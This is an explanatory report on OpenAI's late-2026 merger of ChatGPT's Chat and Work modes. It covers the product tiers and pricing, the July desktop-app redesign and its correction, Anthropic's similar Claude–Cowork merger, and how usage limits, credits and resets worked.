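# OpenAI's merger of ChatGPT's Chat and Work modes, November and December 2026

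## What Chat, Work and Codex are

In early November 2026, OpenAI announced that it would merge Chat and Work, two modes of its chatbot ChatGPT, into one. Mangalam (2026) reported in *OpenAI is merging Chat and Work into one ChatGPT experience* that users would be able to ask questions and get tasks done without changing tabs. OpenAI separately announced that from December one usage limit would cover all of ChatGPT and Codex, its software development agent.

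Most people know ChatGPT as Chat, where the model answers a question and does nothing more until the person types again. Work and Codex are agents, which are AI systems that take a series of actions with tools, such as a browser or a folder of files, to finish a task. For example, an agent might open a spreadsheet, find that the March figures are missing, search a connected mailbox for them and continue the task without further input from the user.

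In late October 2026, just before the announcement, OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Work and Codex* recommended Chat for questions, search, brainstorming and quick help. Work, which OpenAI had launched in July, was for researching a topic, analyzing information, or making a document, spreadsheet, presentation, report or "Site" (an interactive web page or small web app that ChatGPT builds). Codex was for writing and debugging code, running tests and commands, and working in a repository, which stores a software project's files and their history. Axios' *Finding your goldilocks GPT-5.6 model* (2026) said in July that people who don't want to write software with AI don't need Codex.

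The desktop app followed the same division, but grouped Chat and Work together under ChatGPT. Users chose ChatGPT or Codex from a menu at the top left, and switched between Chat and Work with a toggle inside ChatGPT. Chat and Work conversations shared one list of recent chats, while Codex had a separate history. On a phone, users chose between Chat and Work from a dropdown.

### Where the work happens

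Chat works much the same everywhere, and its conversations sync between the web and the desktop app. What Work can do depends more on the device. On the web and on phones, it runs in the cloud, on OpenAI's computers, and cannot directly open files on the user's own machine. In the desktop app, it can open those files once the user opens a local folder and grants access. It can also operate other desktop programs if the user's plan and employer allow it. Users can continue cloud tasks on other devices, but local tasks run on the computer where they started. OpenAI warns that it may store a task's messages and context in the cloud even when the work runs locally, so running a task locally does not guarantee privacy.

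Codex also comes in both kinds. On a developer's own computer, it works with local folders, repositories and the terminal, where programmers type commands. Codex Cloud, which arrived at the end of September, runs each coding task in an isolated workspace on a machine that OpenAI manages, so the task continues while the developer's laptop sleeps. A developer can also reach a desktop Codex chat from a phone, through a tab called Remote, but the chat still runs on the desktop. OpenAI's *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan* explains that a task running on someone's own computer still depends on that computer.

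A project keeps related chats, files and instructions in one place, and a user could start either a Chat or a Work conversation from it. A plugin connects ChatGPT to an outside service such as Gmail, Slack or Google Drive. It can also include "skills", which are saved instructions for a particular job.

### Models and reasoning

A token is the unit of text or other data that a model reads or produces, often a short word or a piece of a longer one. A model can handle a limited number of tokens at once (500,000 by default for GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the October models in Work), and tokens are one of the measures OpenAI uses to charge for extra use. A reasoning model is a model, or a setting of one, that works through a problem at length before answering, and so uses more tokens.

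In Chat, the user chose the amount of reasoning with a slider. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits* says that Instant responds quickly, Medium uses standard reasoning, High uses extended reasoning, and Extra High uses the most reasoning available from the ordinary model. On paid plans from Plus upward, GPT-6 Sol powered all four, although the menu showed it only as "GPT-6". A fifth option, Pro, switched to GPT-6 Pro, which runs on the more capable GPT-6 Astra. At least for Business customers, ChatGPT could add reasoning by itself while Instant stayed selected, and this could use up some of the user's reasoning allowance.

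OpenAI has given two answers about which model Free and Go users had in Chat. The 7 October entry in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) lists GPT-6 Luna, but in late November OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* still listed the older GPT-5.6 Luna. Both are small, fast models, so the difference probably mattered little for everyday questions.

Work and Codex had their own, longer model menu. In late October it included GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. GPT-6.1 Terra was just arriving, and the GPT-5.6 models were still available. OpenAI's *Managing usage with GPT-6 Astra in Work and Codex* recommends Astra for the hardest problems, Sol for a balance of capability and efficiency, Terra for everyday work, and Luna for quick or repetitive jobs. Users who didn't want to learn the differences could leave the menu on Default, which combined models and reasoning levels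 on one slider.

The menu changed again in mid-November, when GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol joined Work and Codex. OpenAI has published conflicting accounts of whether Chat changed too. According to the 1 December version of its *ChatGPT Work and Codex*, regular Chat keeps its existing models. On its page about models in Chat, OpenAI says GPT-6.2 is rolling out in Chat for Instant and the thinking levels, while Pro stays on GPT-6 Pro. The second account is probably more reliable because it is more detailed and even describes the new menu. The 1 December page still described Chat and Work as separate choices, a month after the announcement.

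### Plans and prices

OpenAI sells ChatGPT in tiered plans, priced below in US dollars. The Go price comes from Dupple's *ChatGPT Plus vs Pro* (2026), a buyer's guide updated in October, and the Plus price comes from an older OpenAI help text. The Pro prices come from OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*, and the Business prices are those OpenAI listed in late November.

| Plan | Price per month | Access to Work | Top reasoning setting in Chat |
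|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Desktop app | Instant, plus a "Think" option |
| Go | $8 | Desktop app | Instant, plus a "Think" option |
| Plus | $20 | Web, mobile, desktop | High |
| Pro 100 | $100 | Web, mobile, desktop | Pro |
| Pro 200 | $200 | Web, mobile, desktop | Pro |
| Pro 500 | $500 | Web, mobile, desktop | Pro |
| Business Standard | $25 per seat, or $20 billed annually | Web, mobile, desktop | Pro |
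| Business Premium | $125 per seat, or $100 billed annually | Web, mobile, desktop | Pro |
| Enterprise | By negotiation | Web, mobile, desktop | Pro |

On the web and on phones, Work is limited to paid plans other than Go. In the desktop app, OpenAI made Chat, Work and Codex available on every plan, including Free, according to its launch post, *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026). At launch, Free and Go users had only GPT-5.6 Terra in Work and Codex, while subscribers on Plus and higher plans could choose among three models, according to iGeeksBlog's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work agent with GPT-5.6 models*. Every plan includes Codex, but Codex Cloud requires Plus or higher.

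The three Pro tiers differ mainly in how much use they include, but also in speed. Pro 500 comes with Ultrafast, a setting that returns answers sooner but uses up the allowance faster. Pro 200 has Ultrafast for only one model, and only in Codex. Business is for teams of 2 to 200 people, who can mix the two kinds of seat. Enterprise adds controls for large organizations, and administrators of these managed workspaces can switch Work off for some or all staff. In *Introducing ChatGPT Go*, OpenAI said it planned to test ads on Free and Go in the US and promised to keep the higher plans free of ads.

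### One request through two tabs

Suppose a sales manager on a Business plan needs a presentation about last quarter. The figures are in a spreadsheet on SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service, and the explanations for August's poor results are scattered across Slack messages.

In Chat, she attaches the spreadsheet or picks it from SharePoint, an option OpenAI (2026) made available in both Chat and Work on the web in September. She asks what stands out. ChatGPT answers within seconds or minutes, depending on the reasoning level, and with GPT-6 the answer can include a chart or a side-by-side comparison as well as text. When she asks why August was weak, ChatGPT can also look in Slack if she has connected it. She asks for an outline of ten slides, then builds them herself in PowerPoint. ChatGPT has read two sources and written some text, so she has had nothing to approve beyond connecting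 the services.

In Work, she starts by describing the finished product she wants: ten slides for Thursday's meeting, in the style of last quarter's deck, with the figures from this spreadsheet and the reasons for August from @Slack. Typing "@" and an app's name directs ChatGPT to that app. Without the "@", ChatGPT chooses a plugin based on the wording of the request. Work then splits the job into steps and carries them out, which can take hours on a large project. She can watch, answer its questions or change her request partway through. If the task is running in the cloud, she can also leave and check on it from her phone.

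Work returns a deck. Since mid-October, Business users with access to Space, ChatGPT's area for shared files, have been able to edit these decks with colleagues inside ChatGPT and export them to PowerPoint, PDF or Google Slides. If the meeting recurs, she can have Work update the slides on a schedule or whenever new feedback arrives by email.

If the spreadsheet had been on her own laptop, she would have needed the desktop app, and the first permission request would have come early, when she gave Work access to the folder. OpenAI advises granting access only to the files a task needs. The desktop app also has a feature called Computer Use, which lets ChatGPT click and type in other programs for the user when no plugin exists.

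The user also has to approve before Work changes something outside the conversation. In a demonstration in OpenAI's *Getting started with ChatGPT Work*, Work sorts 12 invented emails in a Gmail account into newsletters, promotions and product updates, as candidates for unsubscribing. It unsubscribes only after the user approves. The sales manager would likewise have to approve if she asked Work to email the finished deck to the board. Users who talk to Work by voice on the web or a phone have to approve on the screen, since it does not accept a spoken yes.

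In Codex, a user can choose "Approve for me", which has a separate automated reviewer check eligible actions that would otherwise have paused for approval. If the reviewer refuses an action, Codex may try a safer approach or return to the user. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on office scenarios of its own choosing, such as deleting data or sharing a dashboard too widely, and found 89% fewer unintended outcomes than with GPT-5.6 Sol. Extra confirmation and automated review reduced unintended outcomes further for both models.

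### Why the tab came first

The sales manager had to pick a tab before typing anything, and her choice determined which models she could use. Notebookcheck reported that when OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra for Plus subscribers in September, many of them could not find it in their usual chat window. Plus included Astra only in Work and Codex, and using it in Chat required a Pro plan. The tab also determined which allowance a request drew on, because Chat had its own limits while Work and Codex shared a separate allowance. It also determined whether she would get a reply or start a longer job.

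So users had to guess how big a job was before starting it. OpenAI's guide to Work advised beginning in Chat if a conversation would do, since longer tasks can take more time and use more credits. That is sensible, but the size of many jobs only becomes clear partway through. For example, a question about August can lead to a chart and then to ten slides.

By October the two tabs had also grown more alike. Both could use plugins, and in the middle of the month OpenAI updated GPT-6 Pro in the Chat tab to let several agents work on parts of a task in parallel, which sounds much like Work. For a Pro subscriber using that model, the toggle increasingly affected which allowance a task counted against rather than what ChatGPT could do.

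## From separate apps to two tabs: March to October 2026

The Chat and Work tabs were less than four months old when OpenAI announced that it would merge them. OpenAI had introduced them as part of an effort to offer fewer separate products, which began with a plan for a single desktop app.

### The March plan

In March 2026, ChatGPT, Codex and the Atlas web browser were separate OpenAI desktop apps. The Wall Street Journal reported that month that OpenAI wanted to combine them into one "superapp". The Decoder (2026), summarizing the Journal's report, said the plan followed a year in which OpenAI released several standalone products that did not always appeal to users and fragmented the company.

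Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, gave the reasons in an internal memo, which The Keyword quotes from the Journal: "We realised we were spreading our efforts across too many apps and stacks." (A stack is the software underneath a product, and a company with three may have to build the same feature three times.) In another line, quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI Reportedly Unifies ChatGPT, Codex, and Atlas in Desktop ‘Superapp’ Push*, Simo wrote that fragmentation had been slowing OpenAI down and making it harder to reach the quality it wanted.

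eWeek traces the change of course to late 2025, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared an internal "code red" and told the company to stop the sprawl. The same article relays a Financial Times report that the redesign would steer users toward partner services such as Canva and Booking.com, so OpenAI had commercial motives as well.

Simo publicly confirmed the plan on 19 March. In a post on X that TechSpot (2026) quotes, Simo wrote that companies go through phases of exploration and refocus, and that when a new bet starts to work, as Codex had, it is important to invest more in it. The app OpenAI released in July looked like Codex.

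Accounts differ on who was in charge. The Decoder reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was temporarily leading the overhaul while Simo handled distribution. TechSpot reported that Simo was in charge, with Brockman helping on product design and on the technical and structural changes. Both relied on the same Journal report and may differ only in emphasis. eWeek later reported that Brockman was permanently leading product strategy and Simo was leading the commercial side.

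### The July launch

When OpenAI launched Work on 9 July, it said that more than 5 million people used Codex every week, and that more than 1 million used it for work outside software development. Work offered Codex's technology to people who had no reason to open a coding tool. Engadget's *OpenAI releases a new ChatGPT tool for all things work related* called the launch OpenAI's biggest step yet toward the super app.

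Users got the new desktop app in one of two ways. For those who already had the Codex app, an ordinary update turned it into an app called ChatGPT. It still opened in Codex for them, according to OpenAI's *Moving to the new ChatGPT desktop app*, and their existing Codex chats and projects were supposed to remain. Those who had the older ChatGPT app saw a prompt to download the new one and could keep the older app under a new name, ChatGPT Classic. In *ChatGPT Business* (2026), a log of changes for Business customers, OpenAI promised that Classic would keep getting model updates and security fixes, but the new agent features went only to the new app.

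On the web and on phones, OpenAI put Chat and Work side by side. In the desktop app, the most prominent menu switched between Work and Codex, while a smaller button opened Chat in a floating window, as 9to5Mac's *OpenAI tweaks chat access in the ChatGPT app for Mac* describes. Users who wanted to chat had to find that button first.

### What users objected to

Complaints appeared immediately on OpenAI's forum and on X. In one forum post, *Desktop app redesign removed chat history from the sidebar*, a longtime Mac user wrote that the old app had been their main work tool, with every chat and project visible on the left. In the new app, the history appeared only in a pop-up window, which loaded slowly and showed older chats a few at a time. The app showed no projects, although the user could still see them on the web.

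A reviewer for TechRadar had the same trouble. The app listed only the five most recent chats, and reaching the rest took several clicks. The reviewer's projects had also disappeared, and the chats they had held about a small-claims case were now scattered through one long list. According to 9to5Mac, the floating window gave no access to earlier conversations, but the reviewer and the forum user could both reach theirs with some effort.

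The new app was also almost ten times the size of the old one, at 1.5 GB against 159 MB. OpenAI had replaced an app written for the Mac with one based on Electron, a framework that packages web pages with a browser to display them. Electron lets a company use much the same code on Mac and Windows, but its apps tend to be large, and many Mac users dislike them.

Work itself came in two versions, cloud and desktop. Cloud conversations did not appear in the desktop app, and desktop conversations stayed on the computer where they began. A user who started a report in Work on a phone would not find it in the desktop app on a laptop. On 10 July, Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, reposted OpenAI's explanation of the product and described it as an unsuccessful attempt at clarification.

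Users also had to work out which mode to use. Some switched between Work and Codex and saw little difference apart from the suggested office plugins. On the web, people who had been typing everything into one box now had to choose between Chat and Work for each request, and the labels did not help much because many people use Chat for work.

### The July correction

Thibault Sottiaux, who was leading the effort to join ChatGPT and Codex, responded the day after the launch. According to 9to5Mac, he promised to put chats and projects back in the sidebar and to make the difference between Work and Codex clearer. OpenAI released the changes on 16 July. When Sottiaux announced them, he conceded that OpenAI had not got things "totally quite right on the first try". Digital Trends' *OpenAI patches ChatGPT desktop after user backlash over its recent redesign* (2026) reported that every plan got the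 fixes, including free accounts.

| Desktop app on 9 July | Desktop app from 16 July |
|---|---|
| The main menu offered Work and Codex | A switcher offers ChatGPT and Codex |
| Chat opened in a floating window | A toggle inside ChatGPT offers Chat and Work |
| Only five recent chats were in view | Chat and Work conversations share one list, "Recents", which users can sort, filter and pin |
| Existing ChatGPT projects were missing | Projects are back, and users can start a Chat or Work conversation from one |
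| Cloud conversations in Work did not appear | They sync across web, phone and desktop, while local ones stay on the computer |

OpenAI left Codex as it was, and kept a feature called Quick Chats for fast conversations.

These changes resolved most of the complaints that things were hard to find. M.G. Siegler, a technology writer, thought OpenAI had basically restored the familiar ChatGPT, with the message box in front and Work as a secondary tab. He still found the app bloated and slower than the old one, and noted that it lacked GPT-Live, OpenAI's voice model. Business customers got GPT-Live in the desktop app a week later, on 23 July.

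Others were harsher. Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Starts Cleaning Up the Utter Mess It Made of ChatGPT* (2026) called the return of Chat the least OpenAI could do, and asked how the company had shipped the app without syncing. It also reported that for anyone who had ever installed the new ChatGPT, the "Install Update" button in the old app's update window only closed the app. Those users had to install ChatGPT Classic by hand.

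The correction did less to help users decide which mode to use. On the desktop it arguably added a decision, because users now had a toggle to set as well as a menu. But it also grouped Work with Chat. At launch, Work had shared a menu with Codex, the product it came from. After 16 July, it shared a toggle, a history and projects with Chat, and in November OpenAI decided to merge the two modes.

### The end of Atlas

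On 9 July OpenAI said that Atlas, the third app in the March plan, would stop working on 9 August. The new desktop app had a built-in browser that ChatGPT could use to read websites, fill in online tools and edit files, and an updated extension put ChatGPT in a sidebar in Google Chrome.

Bookmarks, open tabs and browsing history did not transfer automatically. Users could export their cookies and passwords to the ChatGPT app and their bookmarks to Chrome, but they had to save any open tabs or old pages they wanted to keep. Their ChatGPT conversations remained available because they were stored separately from the browser's data.

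### Anthropic merges Claude and Cowork

Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, had divided its assistant Claude in much the same way somewhat earlier. Its agent for office work, Cowork, applied the abilities of its coding agent, Claude Code, to jobs such as reports and spreadsheets. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) date the first, Mac-only preview to 12 January and the general release on Mac and Windows to 9 April.

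Anthropic then brought chat and Cowork together in steps. On 7 July, two days before OpenAI launched Work, it began putting Cowork on the web and on phones, and gave chat and Cowork one place for projects. Heath (2026) noted that Anthropic's Mike Krieger had hinted on X that closer integration was coming. In late August, Claude's memory began to work across chat and Cowork in the cloud. Anthropic announced the full merger on 16 September in *Claude Cowork and chat are now one Claude*.

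Anthropic's explanation would have sounded familiar to ChatGPT users. *Anthropic merging Claude Cowork with chat* (Hall, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it had built Cowork as a separate place for bigger work and another tool, Claude Design, for visual work. Anthropic said people used both tools but found it frustrating to decide where a task belonged, and work started in one did not carry over to the other. Hall wrote that Claude would go from three modes to two, chat and Claude Code.

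In the merged Claude, every conversation starts as a chat. If a task calls for more than an answer, Claude uses Cowork's abilities in the same conversation, and can read, edit and create files that the user has chosen to share. TestingCatalog's *Claude merges Cowork and chat into one experience* (2026) repeats an example from Anthropic in which a user asks about last week's sales pipeline, then requests a report that flags deals that have slipped, and then asks for five slides for the company's leaders. Claude may ask questions along the way. It keeps working if the user closes the laptop, and the user can check progress on a phone. Afterwards, the user can schedule the same report for every Monday.

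At the same time, Anthropic introduced Claude Docs for documents and Claude Slides for presentations, and made Claude Design available inside ordinary conversations. Claude Code stayed separate, as Codex would in OpenAI's merger.

*Cowork and chat become one Claude* (Vonk, 2026) explains that users can set each conversation to Manual or Auto. In Manual, the default, Claude asks before it acts. In Auto, it continues by itself and checks in when something needs closer review.

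Subscribers to Anthropic's Pro and Max plans got the change first. (Pro costs $20 a month, so its nearest equivalent at OpenAI is Plus.) Team and Free plans were to follow, and Enterprise customers would get at least 30 days' notice. Users had nothing to switch on, and Vonk warned that two people on the same plan might get the change on different days. The rollout was slow, and in early December Anthropic's *Claude Cowork* still included directions for customers without the merged version to find Cowork next to Chat.

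The trade press mostly welcomed the idea. In *Two Claudes for One!*, Vaughan-Nichols (2026) called the line between chatting with Claude and giving it work one of the more confusing distinctions in Anthropic's range. Vonk was more ambivalent. Six weeks earlier, he had published a table comparing Claude Code, Cowork and Dispatch (a way of giving Claude tasks remotely), which the merger made out of date. In his view, there is still a choice between a quick answer and a long job, but the model now makes it.

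Letting Claude make that choice could cost money. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic merges its chat and agentic products into one AI assistant*, pointed out that agents use more tokens than chat, and cited a study by Stanford's Digital Economy Lab which found that agentic coding tasks used roughly 1,000 times as many tokens as simple chat reasoning tasks. Anthropic also tells subscribers that Cowork uses up their limits faster than chat. If the merged Claude treated easy questions as agent tasks, answering them could become much more expensive, though the Stanford figure doesn't measure how often Claude would make that mistake.

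### Whether OpenAI followed Anthropic

When OpenAI's own merger became public in early November, some reporters described it as a response to Anthropic. Erard's (2026) headline, *ChatGPT copia a Claude con un cambio clave*, translates as "ChatGPT copies Claude with a key change". The Hungarian site PCWPlus opened its report, *Az OpenAI egységes ChatGPT-élménnyé akarja összedolgozni a csetelést és a munkát*, by saying that OpenAI was following Anthropic's efforts. 9to5Mac had made a broader argument in July, taking the botched desktop launch as a sign that OpenAI cared more about competing with Anthropic than about polish.

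The press inferred all of this. OpenAI is not known to have said that Anthropic's merger prompted its own. The timing and the similar designs support the idea. Erard's article appeared less than seven weeks after Anthropic's announcement, and both companies joined chat to an agent for office work and left the coding agent in a separate view.

In September, though, reporters had compared Anthropic's merger to OpenAI's plans. Nolan wrote that OpenAI had been pursuing a similar strategy, and *Anthropic brings Cowork directly inside Claude's chat interface* (Wheatley, 2026) likened the merger to OpenAI's superapp. Both described the superapp as still to come, although OpenAI had combined ChatGPT and Codex in one desktop app two months earlier and had already scheduled the end of Atlas.

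The likeness also has a simpler explanation. Each company had built an agent for programmers, adapted it for office work and placed it next to a chatbot, and users of both products then had trouble telling whether to give a task to the chatbot or the agent. Anthropic's merger may well have led OpenAI to act sooner, but after Simo's memo and the July complaints, OpenAI already had enough reason to remove the tabs.

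## How ChatGPT limited use before the merger: July to October 2026

Chat and Work had separate limits as well as separate tabs. A Plus subscriber who reached the Work limit could continue in Chat, even with questions that needed long reasoning. In December, Chat's reasoning settings began to draw on the same allowance as Work and Codex. Whether this left subscribers with less usage depends on how high the old limits were, and OpenAI published only some of them.

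### Limits in Chat

By autumn, ordinary text chat was close to unlimited. In August, OpenAI announced that it would remove the rate limit on text chats for Free and Go users but keep limits on file uploads, images and other tools, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026). In September, AI Toolbox's *ChatGPT Limits 2026* (2026) reported that text chat was unlimited on Plus and Pro too. A few months earlier, Plus and Go subscribers could send 160 messages every three hours before ChatGPT moved them to a smaller model, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*.

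Plus subscribers still had a limit on reasoning, but they could not find out what it was. In March, Zenken's *ChatGPT Usage Limits* (2026) put it at 3,000 messages a week with GPT-5.4 Thinking, then the reasoning model. That is more than 400 a day, which few people would send. By September, AI Toolbox could find no published figure, and at the end of October OpenAI said only that the limit depended on the plan. Subscribers who reached it might be able to continue with another model. OpenAI has not said whether the limit was still close to the March figure.

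OpenAI had also closed a way around the limit. In June, Instant could switch to reasoning on its own for hard questions, and those switches did not count toward the limit on manual use of Thinking. By mid-October, Instant no longer did this on Plus and Pro, except for safety reasons. Subscribers who wanted more reasoning had to move the slider, and OpenAI warned that asking ChatGPT to "think harder" would not change the setting.

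The Pro setting had tighter limits. Business Standard seats got 15 Pro messages a month and Premium seats got 50 a week, to use across GPT-6 Pro and the older GPT-5.6 Sol Pro. Pro 100 also had one weekly allowance for both models. On Pro 200, a subscriber who used up the week's GPT-6 Pro messages dropped to GPT-5.6 at Medium, but could still select GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, which had a separate daily allowance.

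Because these limits counted messages, a trivial question used as much of the limit as a hard one. In the forum post *ChatGPT Pro $100 limit appeared almost immediately after purchase*, written before GPT-6, a new subscriber complained of reaching the Pro limit after doing little more than asking the model its name. OpenAI's support team replied that the limit was based on messages and time, and that it knew of no fault in the counting.

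Counting messages also meant that a long, difficult question counted the same as a short, easy one. For organizations that pay with credits, OpenAI charges 10 credits for a GPT-6 message in Chat whether the user chooses Medium, High or Extra High.

### The two limits on Work and Codex

Work and Codex shared one allowance, which OpenAI measured by how much work the model did. Plus and Business Standard had two caps, one over five hours and one over a week. Every task counted toward both, and work stopped when a user reached either one.

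The five-hour window opens when the user sends a first message in Work or Codex after the previous window has ended. A Plus subscriber who starts at 9:00 and reaches the limit by 11:00 has to wait until 14:00, even if most of her weekly allowance is left. If she sends her next message at 16:00, the new window runs until 21:00.

The weekly period also starts with a user's first request, so two people on the same plan can have different reset days. If the subscriber's week started with her message at 9:00 on Monday, her allowance resets at about 9:00 the following Monday.

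Pro and Business Premium had no five-hour limit by late October, only the longer one. Go had a monthly allowance instead.

OpenAI estimates how many messages a Plus subscriber can send in five hours when the work runs on the subscriber's own computer:

| Model | Messages per five hours on Plus |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 5–45 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 15–160 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 15–150 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 350–3,000 |

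These figures were still current in early December, although OpenAI had not added any for GPT-6.2. Its late October estimates for Business Standard were nearly the same, and also included 35 to 285 messages for GPT-6.1 Terra.

The top of each range is about ten times the bottom, so the estimates are little help in planning a day's work. A subscriber who gives Astra large jobs might get five messages before having to wait. The software vendor Morph notes that OpenAI published no such estimates for the weekly limit, so subscribers could not work out how many full five-hour windows fitted into a week.

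### Why some tasks cost more

The choice of model has the biggest effect on how quickly the allowance is used, as the table suggests. Higher reasoning levels, larger inputs and outputs, and tasks with many steps also use more of it, and cloud tasks can use more than local ones. Fast mode uses the allowance at 2.5 times the standard rate. With GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, Ultrafast uses it at 8 times that rate.

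OpenAI suggests trying a stronger model at a lower reasoning level, because Astra at Low can outperform Sol at High. It also warns that a task uses up allowance even if the agent makes a mistake or never finishes.

Some of Codex's token use is hard to see. In the *Codex Rate Limits Discussion Thread* on OpenAI's forum, a reply giving OpenAI's explanation listed long conversations, large repositories and long instruction files, which the model may have to reread as it works. Codex could also use tokens while it looked idle, for example by updating its memory files after a conversation had ended. The reply described memory as the most common thing to check.

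Some users in the thread, which dates from the GPT-5.5 period, were dissatisfied. One had shortened instructions, narrowed tasks and switched to smaller models, but said the first message of a new conversation could still use about 10% of the short-term limit. Another reported that the same small request used less than 5% of the five-hour limit on a Plus account and 10% to 20% on a Business account, although OpenAI's estimates for the two plans were identical. Differences in conversation length or settings might explain these anecdotes, but users couldn't easily check because they saw only a percentage.

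### Credits

Subscribers who used up their allowance could buy credits to keep using ChatGPT. OpenAI deducts usage from the included allowance first, then from credits. Credits do not unlock models that the plan lacks.

For Work and Codex, OpenAI calculates the charge from three kinds of token: input that the model reads for the first time, cached input (text it has already processed and can reuse cheaply) and output. Each has a price per million tokens:

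Credits = (new input × input rate + cached input × cached rate + output × output rate) ÷ 1,000,000

Suppose a task involves 200,000 tokens of new input, 1 million of cached input and 20,000 of output. At the Business and Enterprise rates OpenAI listed in November, it would cost:

| Model | New input | Cached input | Output | Total credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
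| GPT-6 Sol | 10 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50 | 25 | 25 | 100 |

Morph calculates that a credit is worth 4 cents at the prices OpenAI charges developers, so this task would be worth 4 cents with Luna, 80 cents with Sol and $4 with Astra. In practice, the models would use different numbers of tokens, and a stronger model might finish in fewer steps.

Fast mode uses credits at twice the standard rate and the included allowance at 2.5 times.

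### Resets

OpenAI also restored allowances early. It applied automatic resets to accounts, gave out banked resets that subscribers could save and use before an expiry date, and sold instant resets to some Plus and Pro subscribers. During the delayed launch of GPT-6 Astra, for example, eligible Plus, Pro and Business subscribers received a banked reset on 3 September, another on 4 September and an automatic reset on 7 September.

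A reset restores the allowance to 100%, and any unused allowance does not carry over. OpenAI's *How resets work in Codex* gives the example of a user who applies a banked reset, spends 5% of the new allowance and then receives an automatic reset half an hour later. The automatic reset only takes the user from 95% to 100%, and the banked reset is gone. To prevent some waste, OpenAI lets users apply a banked reset from the usage settings only when at least one of the allowances it covers has less than 80% left.

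A reset can also change the date of the next refresh. If a weekly period due to end on Friday restarts on Tuesday, the next refresh comes the following Tuesday instead of on Friday. A banked reset is therefore most useful to someone who runs out early in the weekly period. Someone who uses it on Thursday night gains only a few hours of access over waiting for the Friday refresh, and may have no reset saved for the next busy week.

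Subscribers could even let Codex apply a banked reset for them once the five-hour or weekly allowance had fallen to 10% or less.

### Six weeks without the five-hour limit

For part of the summer, Plus subscribers had only the weekly limit. On 13 July, four days after Work launched, Android Authority's *OpenAI is learning from Gemini's trouble with usage limits* (2026) reported that OpenAI had temporarily removed the five-hour limit for Plus, Business and Pro after higher-than-expected demand for the new GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI also made GPT-5.6 Sol more efficient, which it said gave users about 10% more usage. At the same time, it cut the amount of text the model could handle at once from 372,000 tokens to 272,000, so that tasks would use less of users' allowances.

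Subscribers could now use up a whole week's allowance in one sitting, and some did. OpenAI restored the five-hour limit for Plus on 25 August. Sottiaux gave two reasons, which Mendes quotes in *OpenAI restores 5-hour Codex and Work limits for ChatGPT Plus users*. He said the limit spread the load on OpenAI's computers, which let the company keep the weekly allowance generous. He also said Plus users, many of them casual or new, would "accidentally eat through their whole weeks usage and then are confused".

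Both reasons are plausible, but OpenAI could have addressed the second more gently, with a warning or an optional cap. The limit also makes the weekly allowance harder to use for people who work in bursts. Someone who saves a project for Saturday can fit only a few windows into the day, however much of the weekly allowance is left.

Pro subscribers still had a weekly limit but no five-hour limit. Sottiaux promised this only for "the upcoming months", which Android Authority's *Bad news* (2026) took to mean that the five-hour limit might return for them too.

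### The October reversal on Pro

At its DevDay developer conference on 29 September, OpenAI launched the $500 Pro plan and announced that it would halve the Work and Codex usage in the $200 plan without lowering the price. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘A new renaissance of creativity’* that the cut would take effect on 30 October, and that OpenAI had promised not to bring back the five-hour limit on Pro 200. New subscribers got the smaller allowance immediately. OpenAI said the smaller allowance reflected "our increasingly efficient models", meaning that users could now do more with each unit.

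At the time, OpenAI sold Pro 100 as five times the Plus allowance and Pro 200 as 20 times. The Chinese finance site 金融界's *OpenAI上调ChatGPTPro等订阅额度，部分套餐翻倍并叫停200美元Pro降额计划* (2026) reported that OpenAI had planned to cut Pro 200 to ten times the Plus allowance and halve its weekly GPT-6 Pro messages in Chat. All three plans would then have cost $20 for each Plus-sized allowance, so Pro 200 subscribers would have lost their bulk discount.

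OpenAI dropped the cut on 29 October, the day before it was due. *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits* (McNeal, 2026) reproduces a post in which Sottiaux wrote that "we heard your kind feedback" and that OpenAI was doubling limits for all three Pro tiers and Business Premium that day.

The post was confusing, because it also told Pro 200 subscribers that their Work and Codex usage would stay the same. OpenAI explained the details on its page about the Pro plans:

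| Plan | Work and Codex allowance from 29 October |
|---|---|
| Plus | Unchanged |
| Pro 100 | Doubled |
| Pro 200, existing higher allowance | Unchanged, with the planned cut canceled |
| Pro 200, newer lower allowance | Doubled, to match the higher one |
| Pro 500 | Doubled |

Longtime Pro 200 subscribers therefore kept their existing limits, and only newer ones got an increase. OpenAI promised an increase for Business Premium in its release notes but gave no multiple, according to *OpenAI、ChatGPT ProのWorkとCodexの利用枠を2倍に。Pro 200の削減は撤回* (2026), an article on the Japanese site 男子ハック that also relays BleepingComputer's report on the reversal. The doubling figure for Business Premium comes from Sottiaux's post.

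The increase did not apply to Chat on Pro 100 and Pro 500, where the weekly limits on GPT-6 Pro messages did not change. Dots, OpenAI's always-on personal agents, also kept a separate allowance.

凤凰网's *ChatGPT额度官宣翻倍，但免费重置可能要没了* (2026) reported that some Plus subscribers asked why OpenAI had left them out again. They had reason to ask, because if the earlier multiples still held, Pro 100 now included ten times the Plus allowance for five times the price. The article also quoted Sottiaux joking that OpenAI had graduated from constantly resetting limits to providing tokens, and its headline suggested that free resets might be ending.

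### What a week on Plus was worth

OpenAI published no figure for the weekly allowance, so outsiders had to measure it. FinOps LLM's *How much Codex does ChatGPT Pro include?* (27 September 2026) put the median value of a full week's Codex allowance on Plus at $67 at developer prices, more than three times the plan's $20 monthly fee.

Codex records with each request the percentage of the weekly allowance used. To estimate what the full allowance was worth, FinOps LLM added up what the requests would have cost a developer, divided the total by the percentage points they had used, and multiplied by 100. For example, if $20 of requests used 30 percentage points, the full week's allowance would be worth about $67.

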